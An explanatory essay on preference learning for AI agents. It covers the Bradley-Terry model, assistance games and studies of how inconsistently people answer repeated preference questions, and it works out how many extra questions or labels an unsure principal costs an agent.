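# Why an AI agent's task of learning what someone wants gets harder and costlier when that person is unsure

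## What does it mean to teach an agent a goal, and in what ways can a person be unsure of it?

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people want from what they say, choose and do. Economists use it to predict behaviour and judge policies. Computer scientists use it to help recommendation services, household robots and chatbots act on people's wishes. Most of the mathematics assumes that a person has a definite goal and reports it imperfectly. But people who ask for help often have no settled goal. They may still be finding out what they like, have conflicting wishes, or want something different by next month.

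Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to find them a flat, and the choice depends on how they weigh rent, commute and quiet. As in economics, the person is called the principal, and the assistant, which acts on their behalf, is called the agent. The agent can read every listing in the city, but the listings don't show how much weight the principal gives to each factor. Teaching the agent the goal means giving it enough evidence about those weights to pick flats the principal would want, including flats the principal has never seen.

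### From answers to scores

A reward function expresses a goal numerically by scoring every outcome according to how much the principal wants it. For example, a reward function for flats might subtract points for each 100 euros of monthly rent and each ten minutes of commute, and add points for a quiet street. Flat A costs 900 euros and is 40 minutes from work, while flat B costs 1,100 euros and is 20 minutes away. Both streets are quiet, so noise doesn't affect the comparison. If the principal puts a weight of 1 on rent and 0.5 on commuting, A scores one point more than B. If the weights are swapped, B scores one point more.

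If the agent signs the lease on B for the principal who cares about rent, that principal loses a point. This loss is the regret, the value lost because the agent acted on what it had learned and not on the true goal. When an agent chooses repeatedly, the losses add up. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines regret as the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the average reward of the best option and that of the option taken.

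Few people could state their weights as numbers. Most can answer a comparison, a question that puts two options side by side and asks which one they prefer. To get from such answers back to scores, the agent needs an assumption about how scores produce answers, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(score A − score B)))

The probability of choosing A rises smoothly with A's lead. The number b sets how steeply it rises, and so how closely the answers follow the scores. At b = 0, the principal picks A half the time, whatever the scores. The rent-minded principal, for whom A leads by one point, picks A 73% of the time at b = 1 and 95% of the time at b = 3, and the probability approaches 100% as b grows. Many authors call b the rationality parameter and write it as β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering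 Rationality*, note that developers typically fix b at one value for all people and all questions.

One answer is enough to show the learning step. Let the agent begin undecided, with a belief of 50% that the principal is rent-minded and 50% that they are commute-minded, and let b be 1. The principal picks A. A rent-minded person would do so with probability 0.73 and a commute-minded one with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior belief by the matching probability and rescales the results to sum to one:

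0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The agent now assigns rent a probability of 73%. A second answer of A would raise that to 88%, while an answer of B would return it to 50%, where it started. If b had been 3, the first answer alone would have raised the probability to 95%.

Information theory can measure the size of this step. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a belief, measured in bits, with one bit for an even split between two possibilities and zero for certainty. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing one quantity, here the answer, reduces uncertainty about another, here the goal. The 73–27 belief still has 0.84 bits of entropy, so the question provides 0.16 bits of information at b = 1. It provides 0.72 bits at b = 3 and none at b = 0, even though the answer is most unpredictable at b = 0. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves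 more generally that an answer can be maximally random and carry almost no information about the difference in reward.

The same applies to chatbots, which developers tune to people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score them. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the most common training objective for such reward models is still based on Bradley-Terry. The book warns that annotators judge under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions, which it says often fail in practice: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between two scores matters, and the answer to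 one pair does not affect the answer to another.

### The assistance game and what it assumes

A principal can teach an agent by answering questions, demonstrating, correcting or explaining, and may choose an action for the sake of what the agent will learn from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this as what researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which a human principal and a robot agent act in a shared world. Chance fixes the starting state of that world and a reward parameter θ, which stands for what the principal cares about; in the flat search, θ would be the three weights. Only the principal observes θ, though both players know how probable each value was beforehand. At every step both see the state, act, watch what the other does, and receive the same reward, calculated with the true θ. This shared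 reward gives the principal a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, without any extra rule.

In their worked example, the principal makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one sort or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a principal thinking only of their own output makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that took this as a preference for paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The principal does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 so that the robot makes 50 of each. Only a principal who knows θ quite precisely can choose this demonstration, however, because at θ = 0.60 the 90 paperclips are worth 54, and making one of each would steer the robot wrong.

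The definition of the game describes θ as fixed and "only observed by" the human. Variants with a "noisily expert" human let the human act imperfectly but still assume that the human knows θ. Because θ is the only private information in the game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the two-player problem to a planning problem for a single actor, which is exponentially easier than the general case. A human who was still discovering θ would also have a growing private history of experiences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) still starts from a human who knows the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference change every round, but the human still observes the current one before acting.

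### Five ways of being unsure

Chan and colleagues describe the standard picture as behaviour that is noisily optimal with respect to stationary preferences, meaning that people know what they want, it stays the same, and they usually choose it. This allows only for random error. A principal who prefers A might misread the rent on B, forget which flat was which, or tap the wrong photograph. If asked again, they would probably get it right, and b describes how likely that is.

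Flat C is as close to work as B and costs only 800 euros, but it is above a bar. A principal who has always lived on quiet streets may have no idea how much they value quiet. If they hesitate, it is because they have not yet learned their own tastes, not because they have made a slip. They would learn more from a week of broken sleep than from a long list of questions, and their answers will change as they find out. Chan and colleagues model this situation as an "assistive" bandit, in which the principal discovers rewards only by trying the options.

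Someone else may know exactly what a long commute and a high rent are like and still be torn. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) traces such conflict to good reasons for and against each option, and describes an experiment much like the flat search. Some participants were offered a flat at $290 a month, 25 minutes from campus, and another at $350, 7 minutes away. They could take one or keep searching, at some risk of losing the flats they had found. Others were offered the $290 flat and one that cost $330 and was just as far from campus, so the more expensive flat had no advantage. Averaged across these choices and the study's choices between gambles, people asked for another option 64% of the time under conflict and 40% of the time without it. The $290 flat was available in both conditions, so a person who was maximising a score should have had no more reason to keep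 looking under conflict.

*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, with a total sample of 26,703, that cast doubt on this link between conflict and putting off a choice. The doubt is about what people do when they are torn, so how often people are torn remains an open question.

A conflicted principal can eventually discover a preference they already had, but a principal with incomplete preferences may have no ranking of the two flats. In that case, they neither prefer one flat to the other nor find them equally good. A rough test is to take ten euros off A's rent. The discount should lead someone who finds the flats exactly equal to choose A, whereas someone with no ranking may still be unable to decide.

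A principal can also be quite certain in March and quite certain of the opposite in June, because their employer has meanwhile told everyone to work from home three days a week and the commute now matters much less. Both answers were correct when given, and an agent that averages them won't match what the principal wanted in either month.

### Why the answers alone do not tell them apart

If the agent includes the choice between A and B in its questions ten times over a month and the principal picks A six times, the Bradley-Terry formula with b set to 1 gives A a lead of about 0.4 points. But several explanations fit that count. The principal may have a clear preference but sometimes answer carelessly. They may also have been guessing until they tried the commute, leaned towards whichever consideration was on their mind that day, picked arbitrarily between flats they cannot rank, or changed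 their mind after the sixth question. The order of the answers would help distinguish some of these explanations, but a data set in which each question is asked only once has no repeated answers to compare.

Even if error were the only possibility, the count would determine only the product of b and the lead. A lead of 0.4 with b at 1 predicts the same answers as a lead of 4 with b at 0.1. Xing extends this with a model in which b represents attention and varies from question to question, and people also have defaults, such as picking whatever comes first. Xing proves that, in general, no method can use choice probabilities alone to distinguish reward, attention and default. A near-even split may mean that two flats are close in value, or that they differ greatly in some respect that is hard to see, as when one listing mentions the bar downstairs only in its last line.

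The flat a person chooses more often can have the lower underlying utility if the noise in their choices is lopsided, as *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows. Suppose flat A feels one point better on 60% of days, and flat B feels two points better on the other 40%. The principal picks A six times in ten, although B is better by 0.2 points on average. Bradley-Terry rules this case out by assuming that the noise is symmetrical.

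Alós-Ferrer and colleagues address this by timing the answers. People generally decide faster when the difference between options is large, so in the example the votes for B would come quickly. If A wins the majority and the choices of B are not much faster than the choices of A, then A's utility is at least as high as B's, whatever the shape of the noise. This method recovers the direction of an average preference, but it can't show whether the variation around that average came from slips, fluctuating taste or something else. It also assumes that there is an underlying utility to recover.

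An agent can separate slips from changes of mind by repeating questions, if it spaces the repetitions properly. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) put the same choice to a person twice within a short session, hidden among other questions, and then again in later sessions. They treat a reversal within a session as error and use it to estimate how often the person slips. They count variation between sessions as a change in true preference if it exceeds what such slips would produce. They also show with simulated data that methods using only the overall proportion of choices can fail to identify the process that generated the choices. Their design makes the simplifying assumption that true preferences stay fixed during a session. If a torn principal leaned towards the cheap flat at ten o'clock and the near one at a quarter past, the method would treat the change as an error.

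## How often do people give different answers to the same question?

Most surveys that gather preferences for AI systems include each question only once, so their data can't be used to tell whether someone would answer differently a few days later. In two studies, overlapping teams, mainly at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities, repeated their questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a choice that most people would take seriously.

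### The kidney studies

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed participants 60 pairs of invented patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants had to pick one patient from each pair, with no option to say they were undecided. Six pairs appeared in every session with their details reordered. Three were easy pairs, chosen so that nearly everyone would agree, and three were hard pairs, chosen so that people would split. In the larger of two experiments, with 52 people, participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the hard ones. Only five of the 52 answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

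One easy pair differed on all five facts shown, as the hard pairs did, so the hard pairs were not hard simply because they contained more to compare. In that easy pair, four of the five facts favoured the same patient.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test with 404 people and varied how much the facts about the two patients conflicted. Each patient was now described by eight facts, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants saw six pairs twice in each of three to five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. In two of the pairs, one fact favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

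Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of times a participant gave their more common answer to a repeated question. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was lower for the lopsided pairs.

Those percentages indicate more inconsistency than they seem to, because response stability cannot fall below 0.5. A participant who tossed a coin at each of six showings would usually favour one patient by chance, and would score about 0.66 on average. Guessing therefore produces an instability of about 34%, and 20% is more than half of that. Instability among the public could also be higher, because two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed all the attention checks did not complete three valid sessions, and they may have been less careful than those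 who did.

### Close calls and shifting weights

To find out what was associated with instability, Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers on the pairs that were not repeated. They counted a pair as difficult for a participant if the model gave its two patients similar scores. In the regression, each additional point of difference between the scores was associated with about 4 percentage points more response stability. Participants who spread their weight over more facts were less stable, as were those who took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability is more than random noise because it is related to how people deliberate.

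The link with difficulty only weakly supports that conclusion, because random error of the Bradley-Terry kind would produce the same link. A careless participant would also tend to get small fitted weights spread over many facts, which would make all their pairs look close and their reasoning look complex.

The earlier study offers better evidence against carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues added a window asking participants to confirm each choice, and participants went back to change their choice in fewer than 2% of showings. Participants also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. If participants had been rushing, those answers should have been faster.

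Six repeated pairs give little evidence of whether someone's whole way of choosing has changed, so Keswani and colleagues measured model stability. They fitted a separate model to each session's 60 answers, used the models to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and counted how often two sessions' predictions matched, correcting for chance. For example, if two models match on 80% of comparisons and chance would give 50%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability fell as the time between sessions grew. The effect was small, with a rank correlation of −0.12, but slips that are equally likely on any day would not produce it.

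Some of the mismatch between sessions comes from fitting a model to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much by simulating participants who followed fixed rules without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant matched on 88.6% of comparisons, while those of real participants matched on 79.6%. So more than half of the apparent change within a person could come from the method. Models of two different people matched on 73.4%, which is only 6.2 points lower than for the same person, but this gap is probably understated because the models of different people used answers from all their sessions, while the within-person models used one session each.

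The larger study mainly adds evidence of how such answers affect a system that learns from them. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 who were stable on both and 153 who were unstable on both. They trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A language model (GPT-2) trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points but was less accurate for every group.

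No learning method could close all of that gap. If a person departs from their usual answer one time in five, even a perfect model of their usual answers will be wrong that often. Keswani and colleagues also found that predictions got worse with time, which a constant rate of slips would not explain. For the participants who were unstable on both measures, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the further ahead they predicted. The trend for the second session fell just short of significance. An agent that learned such a person's priorities in one sitting would be losing accuracy within two weeks.

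### Disagreeing with others and disagreeing with oneself

In one of the hard pairs that Boerstler and colleagues used, 52.9% of all choices went to the first patient, although the average participant gave the same answer 86.4% of the time. Most of the split came from participants disagreeing with one another rather than from individuals changing their answers. An agent that serves one person needs to know only how consistent that person is, but published figures on the annotators who judge chatbot answers mostly describe agreement between people.

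*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) reports "intra-annotator disagreement", the usual term for one person's inconsistency, but its 70% figure is the average agreement between annotators who chose the better of two outputs. More recent figures vary widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, when chance would have given 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.118 in that paper and 0.238 in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), where annotators chose between research proposals. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five labels for each turn of a conversation, and all five matched on about a quarter of the items.

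At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine annotators' ratings of 300 model answers. Such correlations can be high when the answers differ greatly in quality, even if the same annotators would disagree about which of two good answers is better.

There are fewer figures on how consistently one person answers. The most direct figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), whose participants compared chatbot answers to their own past queries. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. When they had first called one answer "much better", they repeated the preference 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the difference could be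 due to chance, but it led the researchers to test their models only on the stronger preferences.

The 68% is closer to the kidney results than it seems, because it compares two single answers, either of which may be the unusual one. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p each time, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.2 this is 32%, which leaves 68% agreement. So these judgments of chatbot answers were about as repeatable as the less stable kidney choices. The match is only rough, since participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change.

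*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that annotators rated the similarity of two responses very consistently when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. However, rating similarity does not require a preference for either response.

Ratings that people had given for other purposes suggest a more serious problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched an existing data set, PRISM, for cases where an annotator had scored near-identical exchanges more than once. The scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second data set, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than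 30 points in 17% of pairs, though a change in wording can itself shift a preference.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent answers are skewed in one direction, collecting more of them won't remove the skew. Some of the skew may come from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves the resulting reward models.

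Some quality checks nevertheless treat inconsistency as a sign of low effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes showing annotators some items twice and basing part of their pay on how often their answers match, on the grounds that a fully committed annotator should be consistent over time. The slow, contradictory answers in the kidney study suggest that this rule would sometimes penalise people for thinking hard about a close decision.

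### Do people know when their answers are unreliable?

An agent cannot ask every question twice, but it could ask the principal how sure they are. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, the economists Enke and Graeber (2023) tested whether such statements are informative, using experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, people named the sum of money that was worth as much to them as a lottery ticket. They then said how certain they were, in percent, that their true valuation lay within a one-dollar window around that sum. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, and participants reported some in more than 80% of these decisions.

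Stated doubt was strongly correlated with how much people's decisions varied when the same problem came up again. Some people also consistently expressed more doubt than others, with a correlation of about 0.7 across repeated decisions of the same type. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) found a similar pattern in choices between payments on different dates. People contradicted themselves on about 5% of the easiest problems and about four times as many of the hardest, and they thought they were more likely to have chosen wrongly on the problems where contradictions were more common. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber also use stated doubt to explain why such choices often violate transitivity.

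It is less clear what people are unsure about. Enke and Graeber describe their question as a composite measure that reflects faulty memory, imprecise perception and trouble with calculation as well as uncertainty about one's tastes. When they wrote the probabilities or payoffs as algebraic expressions, doubt increased, although nobody's taste for money had changed. A principal who says "I'm 60% sure" about a flat may not know how much they mind noise, or may be struggling to add up the service charges.

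Doubt and inconsistency also don't have to be linked. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues prove in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) that the randomness of a person's choices, their confidence in being right and the value they get from choosing are unrelated in general. Linking them takes extra assumptions, for instance about the kind of information people receive.

An agent that takes doubt and inconsistency as signs of poor judgment can trust the wrong person, as a made-up flat search shows. Suppose nine in ten flats of a certain type are one point better than a person's current flat, while the tenth is above a bar and five points worse. Someone who never checks for a bar takes every such flat without wavering, can be 90% confident each time, and gains 0.4 points on average. A second person asks a neighbour, who always mentions a real bar but also reports one that isn't there for 15%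 of quiet flats. This person turns down every flat with a reported bar. Asked twice about the same quiet flat, they may give different answers, and they make the better choice only 86.5% of the time. But they gain 0.77 points on average, because they never take a flat above a bar.

### Error, reflection and change

Suppose a principal prefers flat A on Monday and Wednesday, but flat B on Friday. The agent can't tell from the answers alone why Friday's was different. If it was a slip, the agent should choose A. If the principal has thought about it more carefully, or their office has moved, Friday's answer is the better guide.

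In Keswani and colleagues' data, participants with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went by. They may have become tired and started taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers better to learn from, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later ones better. Participants who kept weighing many facts and changing their answers may not have formed a view yet, or may have felt that each patient deserved a fresh look.

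The researchers could have narrowed this down a little by using reversals within a session to estimate slips, as Birnbaum and Wan do, since each repeated pair appeared twice per session. Response stability, however, pools these with reversals between answers given days apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort changed answers by cause. Of 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, they attribute 25 to "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 to preferences the annotator formed on the spot. But they infer the cause from the content and the scores, reasoning for example that nobody has a stable view about a greeting. An inattentive annotator could have produced many of the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which makes inattention less likely overall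 but doesn't establish the cause of any single case.

Getting the same answer repeatedly is not conclusive either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the researchers did not mean to ask.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn people's reasons as well as their choices. Their results suggest that the reasons people give will need checking too. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched the choices least well among participants with the most stable answers, who said they had considered more facts than their choices reflected. The difference between groups was borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

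## How many more questions does an unsure principal cost?

An agent can make up for unreliable answers by asking more questions. Information theory gives the minimum number needed, which rises slowly while errors are rare and steeply once the answers are close to random.

### What one answer can teach

Suppose the agent in the flat search considers 32 possible weights for commuting and 32 for quiet, both relative to rent. If all 1,024 possible goals are equally likely, the agent's belief has log2(1,024) = 10 bits of entropy. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, which happens when the question splits the remaining probability in half. A principal who never errs therefore has to answer at least ten questions.

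Now suppose the principal's answers contradict their true preference at an error rate of e. Even an agent that knew the goal would be unsure which answer was coming, because it could not foresee the errors. The entropy of that remaining doubt is

H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

An answer has at most one bit of entropy, and errors account for H(e) of it, where e is the error rate. Each answer can therefore give the agent at most 1 − H(e) bits of information about the goal. At an error rate of 20%, H(e) is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.722, so each answer provides at most 0.278 bits. Learning ten bits about the goal then takes at least 10 / 0.278 ≈ 36 questions.

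| Error rate | Most bits per answer | Fewest questions to find one goal in 1,024 | Repetitions that settle one comparison with 95% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.714 | about 14 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.278 | about 36 | 7 |
| 30% | 0.119 | about 84 | about 15 |
| 40% | 0.029 | about 344 | about 65 |

Raising the error rate from zero to 5% adds only four questions, while raising it from 30% to 40% adds 260. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answer about one time in five on their least stable choices, which corresponds to the 20% row.

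Real searches usually take longer than this minimum, because two flats rarely divide the remaining goals evenly. Accepting a 5% chance of settling on the wrong goal saves the agent few questions. By Fano's inequality, the requirement falls from 10 bits to about 9.2, or 33 questions at an error rate of 20%. Xing uses the same kind of argument to calculate how many labels a learner needs when evaluators have limited attention.

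### Asking the same question again

The simplest remedy for errors is to repeat a question and follow the majority. After n answers, the number of correct ones exceeds half by n(1/2 − e) on average, with a typical chance variation of √(n e(1 − e)). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the excess has to be about 1.64 times that variation. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.7 e(1 − e) / (1/2 − e)²

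As e approaches one half, the top of this fraction barely changes, so the number of answers needed grows as 1/(1/2 − e)². When the gap between the error rate and one half halves, the principal has to give about four times as many answers. At an error rate of 45%, settling one comparison takes about 270 answers.

However, repeating every question a fixed number of times wastes answers. Suppose ten halving questions would identify the goal and the error rate is 20%. Asking each one 15 times takes 150 answers and gives a 96% chance that all ten majorities are right. If the agent instead stops repeating a question once one answer leads by four, it needs about 66 answers on average for the same reliability. It can get closer to the minimum of 36 by always asking the question that would best divide its current belief, even if earlier questions aren't settled.

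An agent that needs only a shortlist doesn't have to learn the person's whole goal. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives a minimum expected number of comparisons for finding the best few options. This minimum depends on the options' actual utilities.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one answer doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. Suppose a principal misreads one listing in five, and misreads it the same way every time. Asking the same question seven times would produce seven identical answers. An agent that assumed independent errors at a rate of 20% would then be more than 99.99% confident, but would still be wrong about one comparison in five. Asking about a different pair of flats would help if the mistake came from one badly written listing, but not if the principal thinks "lively street" means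 a pleasant one, because every listing with that phrase would produce the same error.

### Errors with a pattern

Researchers who train simulated robots from comparisons have built filters that detect wrong answers, usually assuming that errors are spread evenly at random. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a leading filter, RIME, on errors that follow a pattern. They had a scripted teacher compare short clips of movement by their true scores, then reversed 10 to 40% of its answers. In one condition they chose the answers to reverse at random. In another, called margin-dependent noise, they reversed answers about clips that the learned reward function currently scored as nearly equal.

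RIME accepts answers that fit the reward function learned so far and reverses those that clash with it. It can detect a random error about two clips with very different predicted scores because the error clashes strongly, but an error about two clips with nearly equal scores hardly clashes. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, robots trained with 30% random errors scored 473 on average, compared with 182 for margin-dependent errors, which are more likely when two clips are close in value. At 40%, the scores were 309 and 2.

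In a walking task the order was reversed at 30%, with 363 for random errors and 498 for margin-dependent ones. Each figure is an average of five runs, which varied widely. The margin-dependent condition is also probably harsher than working with a human principal, because its errors depend on the agent's own uncertainty, which the principal can't see.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME missed first place in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in the walking task and 56% in a four-legged one. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result is clear evidence against the filter.

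Errors did less harm when they mostly involved similar options. When the researchers reversed 40% of answers in the walking task but concentrated the errors on similar clips, the robot scored 360, compared with 120 for random errors. In another test, a small vision-language model taught an agent a pole-balancing task. The model gave the wrong answer 45.8% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images, and the agent scored −201, far better than the −2,237 it scored with random errors at the same rate.

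An average error rate can therefore overstate how many extra questions the agent needs. Suppose a principal guesses on 40% of pairs and is always right on the other 60%. Their error rate is 20%, but if the agent can tell which pairs are which, each answer provides 0.6 bits on average. The minimum number of questions needed to find one goal among 1,024 then falls from 36 to 17.

### Training language models on wrong labels

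Language-model developers can measure the damage by reversing some of the labels in their preference data. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with one dialogue and one summarization data set. They trained small models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred responses without building a separate reward model. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the trained model's responses were better than the starting model's. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

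For Llama-3.2-3B, the win rate on dialogue fell from 85.4% with the original labels to 80.4% with a fifth of them reversed and 69.8% with two fifths reversed. On summaries, it fell from 72.2% to 64.6% and then 56.1%. Reversing two fifths of the labels therefore removed 44% of the improvement over a 50% win rate on dialogue and 73% of it on summaries. Reversed labels also hurt reward models trained to choose the best of 20 responses. With Qwen-3-1.7B on dialogue, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 43.9%, so the chosen responses were worse than the model's default responses.

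These losses are smaller than you might expect from the bits per answer. The original labels already contained errors, and if one in five was wrong, reversing 40% of them at random would raise the error rate to 44%. Each label would then provide about 0.01 bits, roughly a twenty-seventh of what it did before. Training can still work because random reversals below 50% shrink the preferred response's lead without changing which response would get most of the labels. A large data set can reveal a small lead, but a principal who answers 40 questions doesn't provide that much data.

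A corrected training method from Wang and colleagues recovers much of the loss. On dialogue, it achieved 90.8% with the original labels and 85.6% with 40% of them reversed. Standard training makes its largest adjustments for labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. The corrected method almost ignores those labels, so it would also discount a principal who correctly contradicted the model. The theory assumes that one response in each pair is definitely better, so it treats every dissenting label as an error.

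An older correction, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, subtracts the expected effect of reversed labels and divides the result by 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. This division scales the result up by about 1.7 times at an error rate of 20% and 5 times at 40%. At 50% the divisor is zero, so the formula can't be used. The guide gives 5 to 20% as the range for most real annotation, while Wang and colleagues cite 20 to 40%.

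Plain DPO was also highly sensitive to reversed labels in tests with other data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reversed up to 30% of safety labels, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of reversal depend on the example. Corrected methods lost less performance in both. The damage may not show up in routine checks. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), win rates fell as label noise increased, but accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed and rose slightly for one method.

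More data can eventually compensate for random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry errors don't change the long-run limit on performance, although with a fixed number of labels the guarantee depends on how large the noise is relative to differences in true reward. But the proof assumes that labels are independent. Xing shows that when attention varies between questions, the Bradley-Terry fit can be wrong even with unlimited data.

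### Close calls and one-sided choices

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a principal's error rate depends on the difference in scores between the two flats. With b set to 1, if the better flat leads by d points, the principal picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)). An agent that follows a single answer loses d/(1 + exp(d)) points on average. When the lead is 0.1 points, the answer is wrong 47.5% of the time, but the average loss is only 0.05 points. The average loss peaks at 0.28 points when the lead is about 1.3, and falls to 0.03 when the lead is 5.

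Settling the 0.1-point comparison with 95% reliability would take about 1,080 repetitions and save the agent less than 0.05 points. An agent that only needs to choose well can leave such near-ties unsettled.

When the principal's answers are nearly unanimous, the agent learns which option the principal prefers but little about how strongly. If that option leads by 5 points, about one answer in 150 should go against it, and if it leads by 10, about one in 22,000. A hundred identical answers would be unsurprising in either case. Yet the agent may need the size of the lead to judge how much extra rent a quiet street is worth.

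The number of answers needed to measure a lead follows from the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. If p is the probability of choosing the better flat, the observed share of such choices has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The slope of the curve at that point is p(1 − p). Dividing the error by the slope gives the standard error of the estimated lead, 1/√(n p(1 − p)). To bring it down to s points, the agent needs approximately

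n ≈ (exp(d) + 2 + exp(−d)) / s²

Estimating the lead with a standard error of half a point takes 16 answers when the flats are tied, about 600 when the lead is 5, and about 88,000 when it is 10. If leads can be as large as R, the number of answers needed can grow as exp(R)/s², where s is the standard error. The lead is therefore much easier to measure when the principal wavers now and then than when they never do.

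In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same exponential factor in all earlier guarantees for online training, where people compare new responses as the model produces them. Some methods compare each new response with one from an older, weaker model. This is like comparing every flat in the city with the same damp basement. Nearly all of them win, so the answers don't show which is best.

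Their algorithm periodically replaces the comparison model with the latest improved one, which keeps the two responses closer in quality. When a response is at most one point better than the one it is compared with, the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most 20R times the gap between their probabilities of winning. The number of comparisons therefore grows as a power of R instead of exponentially.

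*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also achieves regret that is polynomial in all the model's parameters, but only in a simplified setting without prompts. The paper does not settle whether its rate is the best possible. Other recent results slow the growth of regret over time but do not remove every exponential factor. The regret bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it includes a factor of exp(η), where a larger η lets training move the model further from its starting point. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that total regret can stay bounded however long training continues, under conditions that rule out arbitrarily small positive losses.

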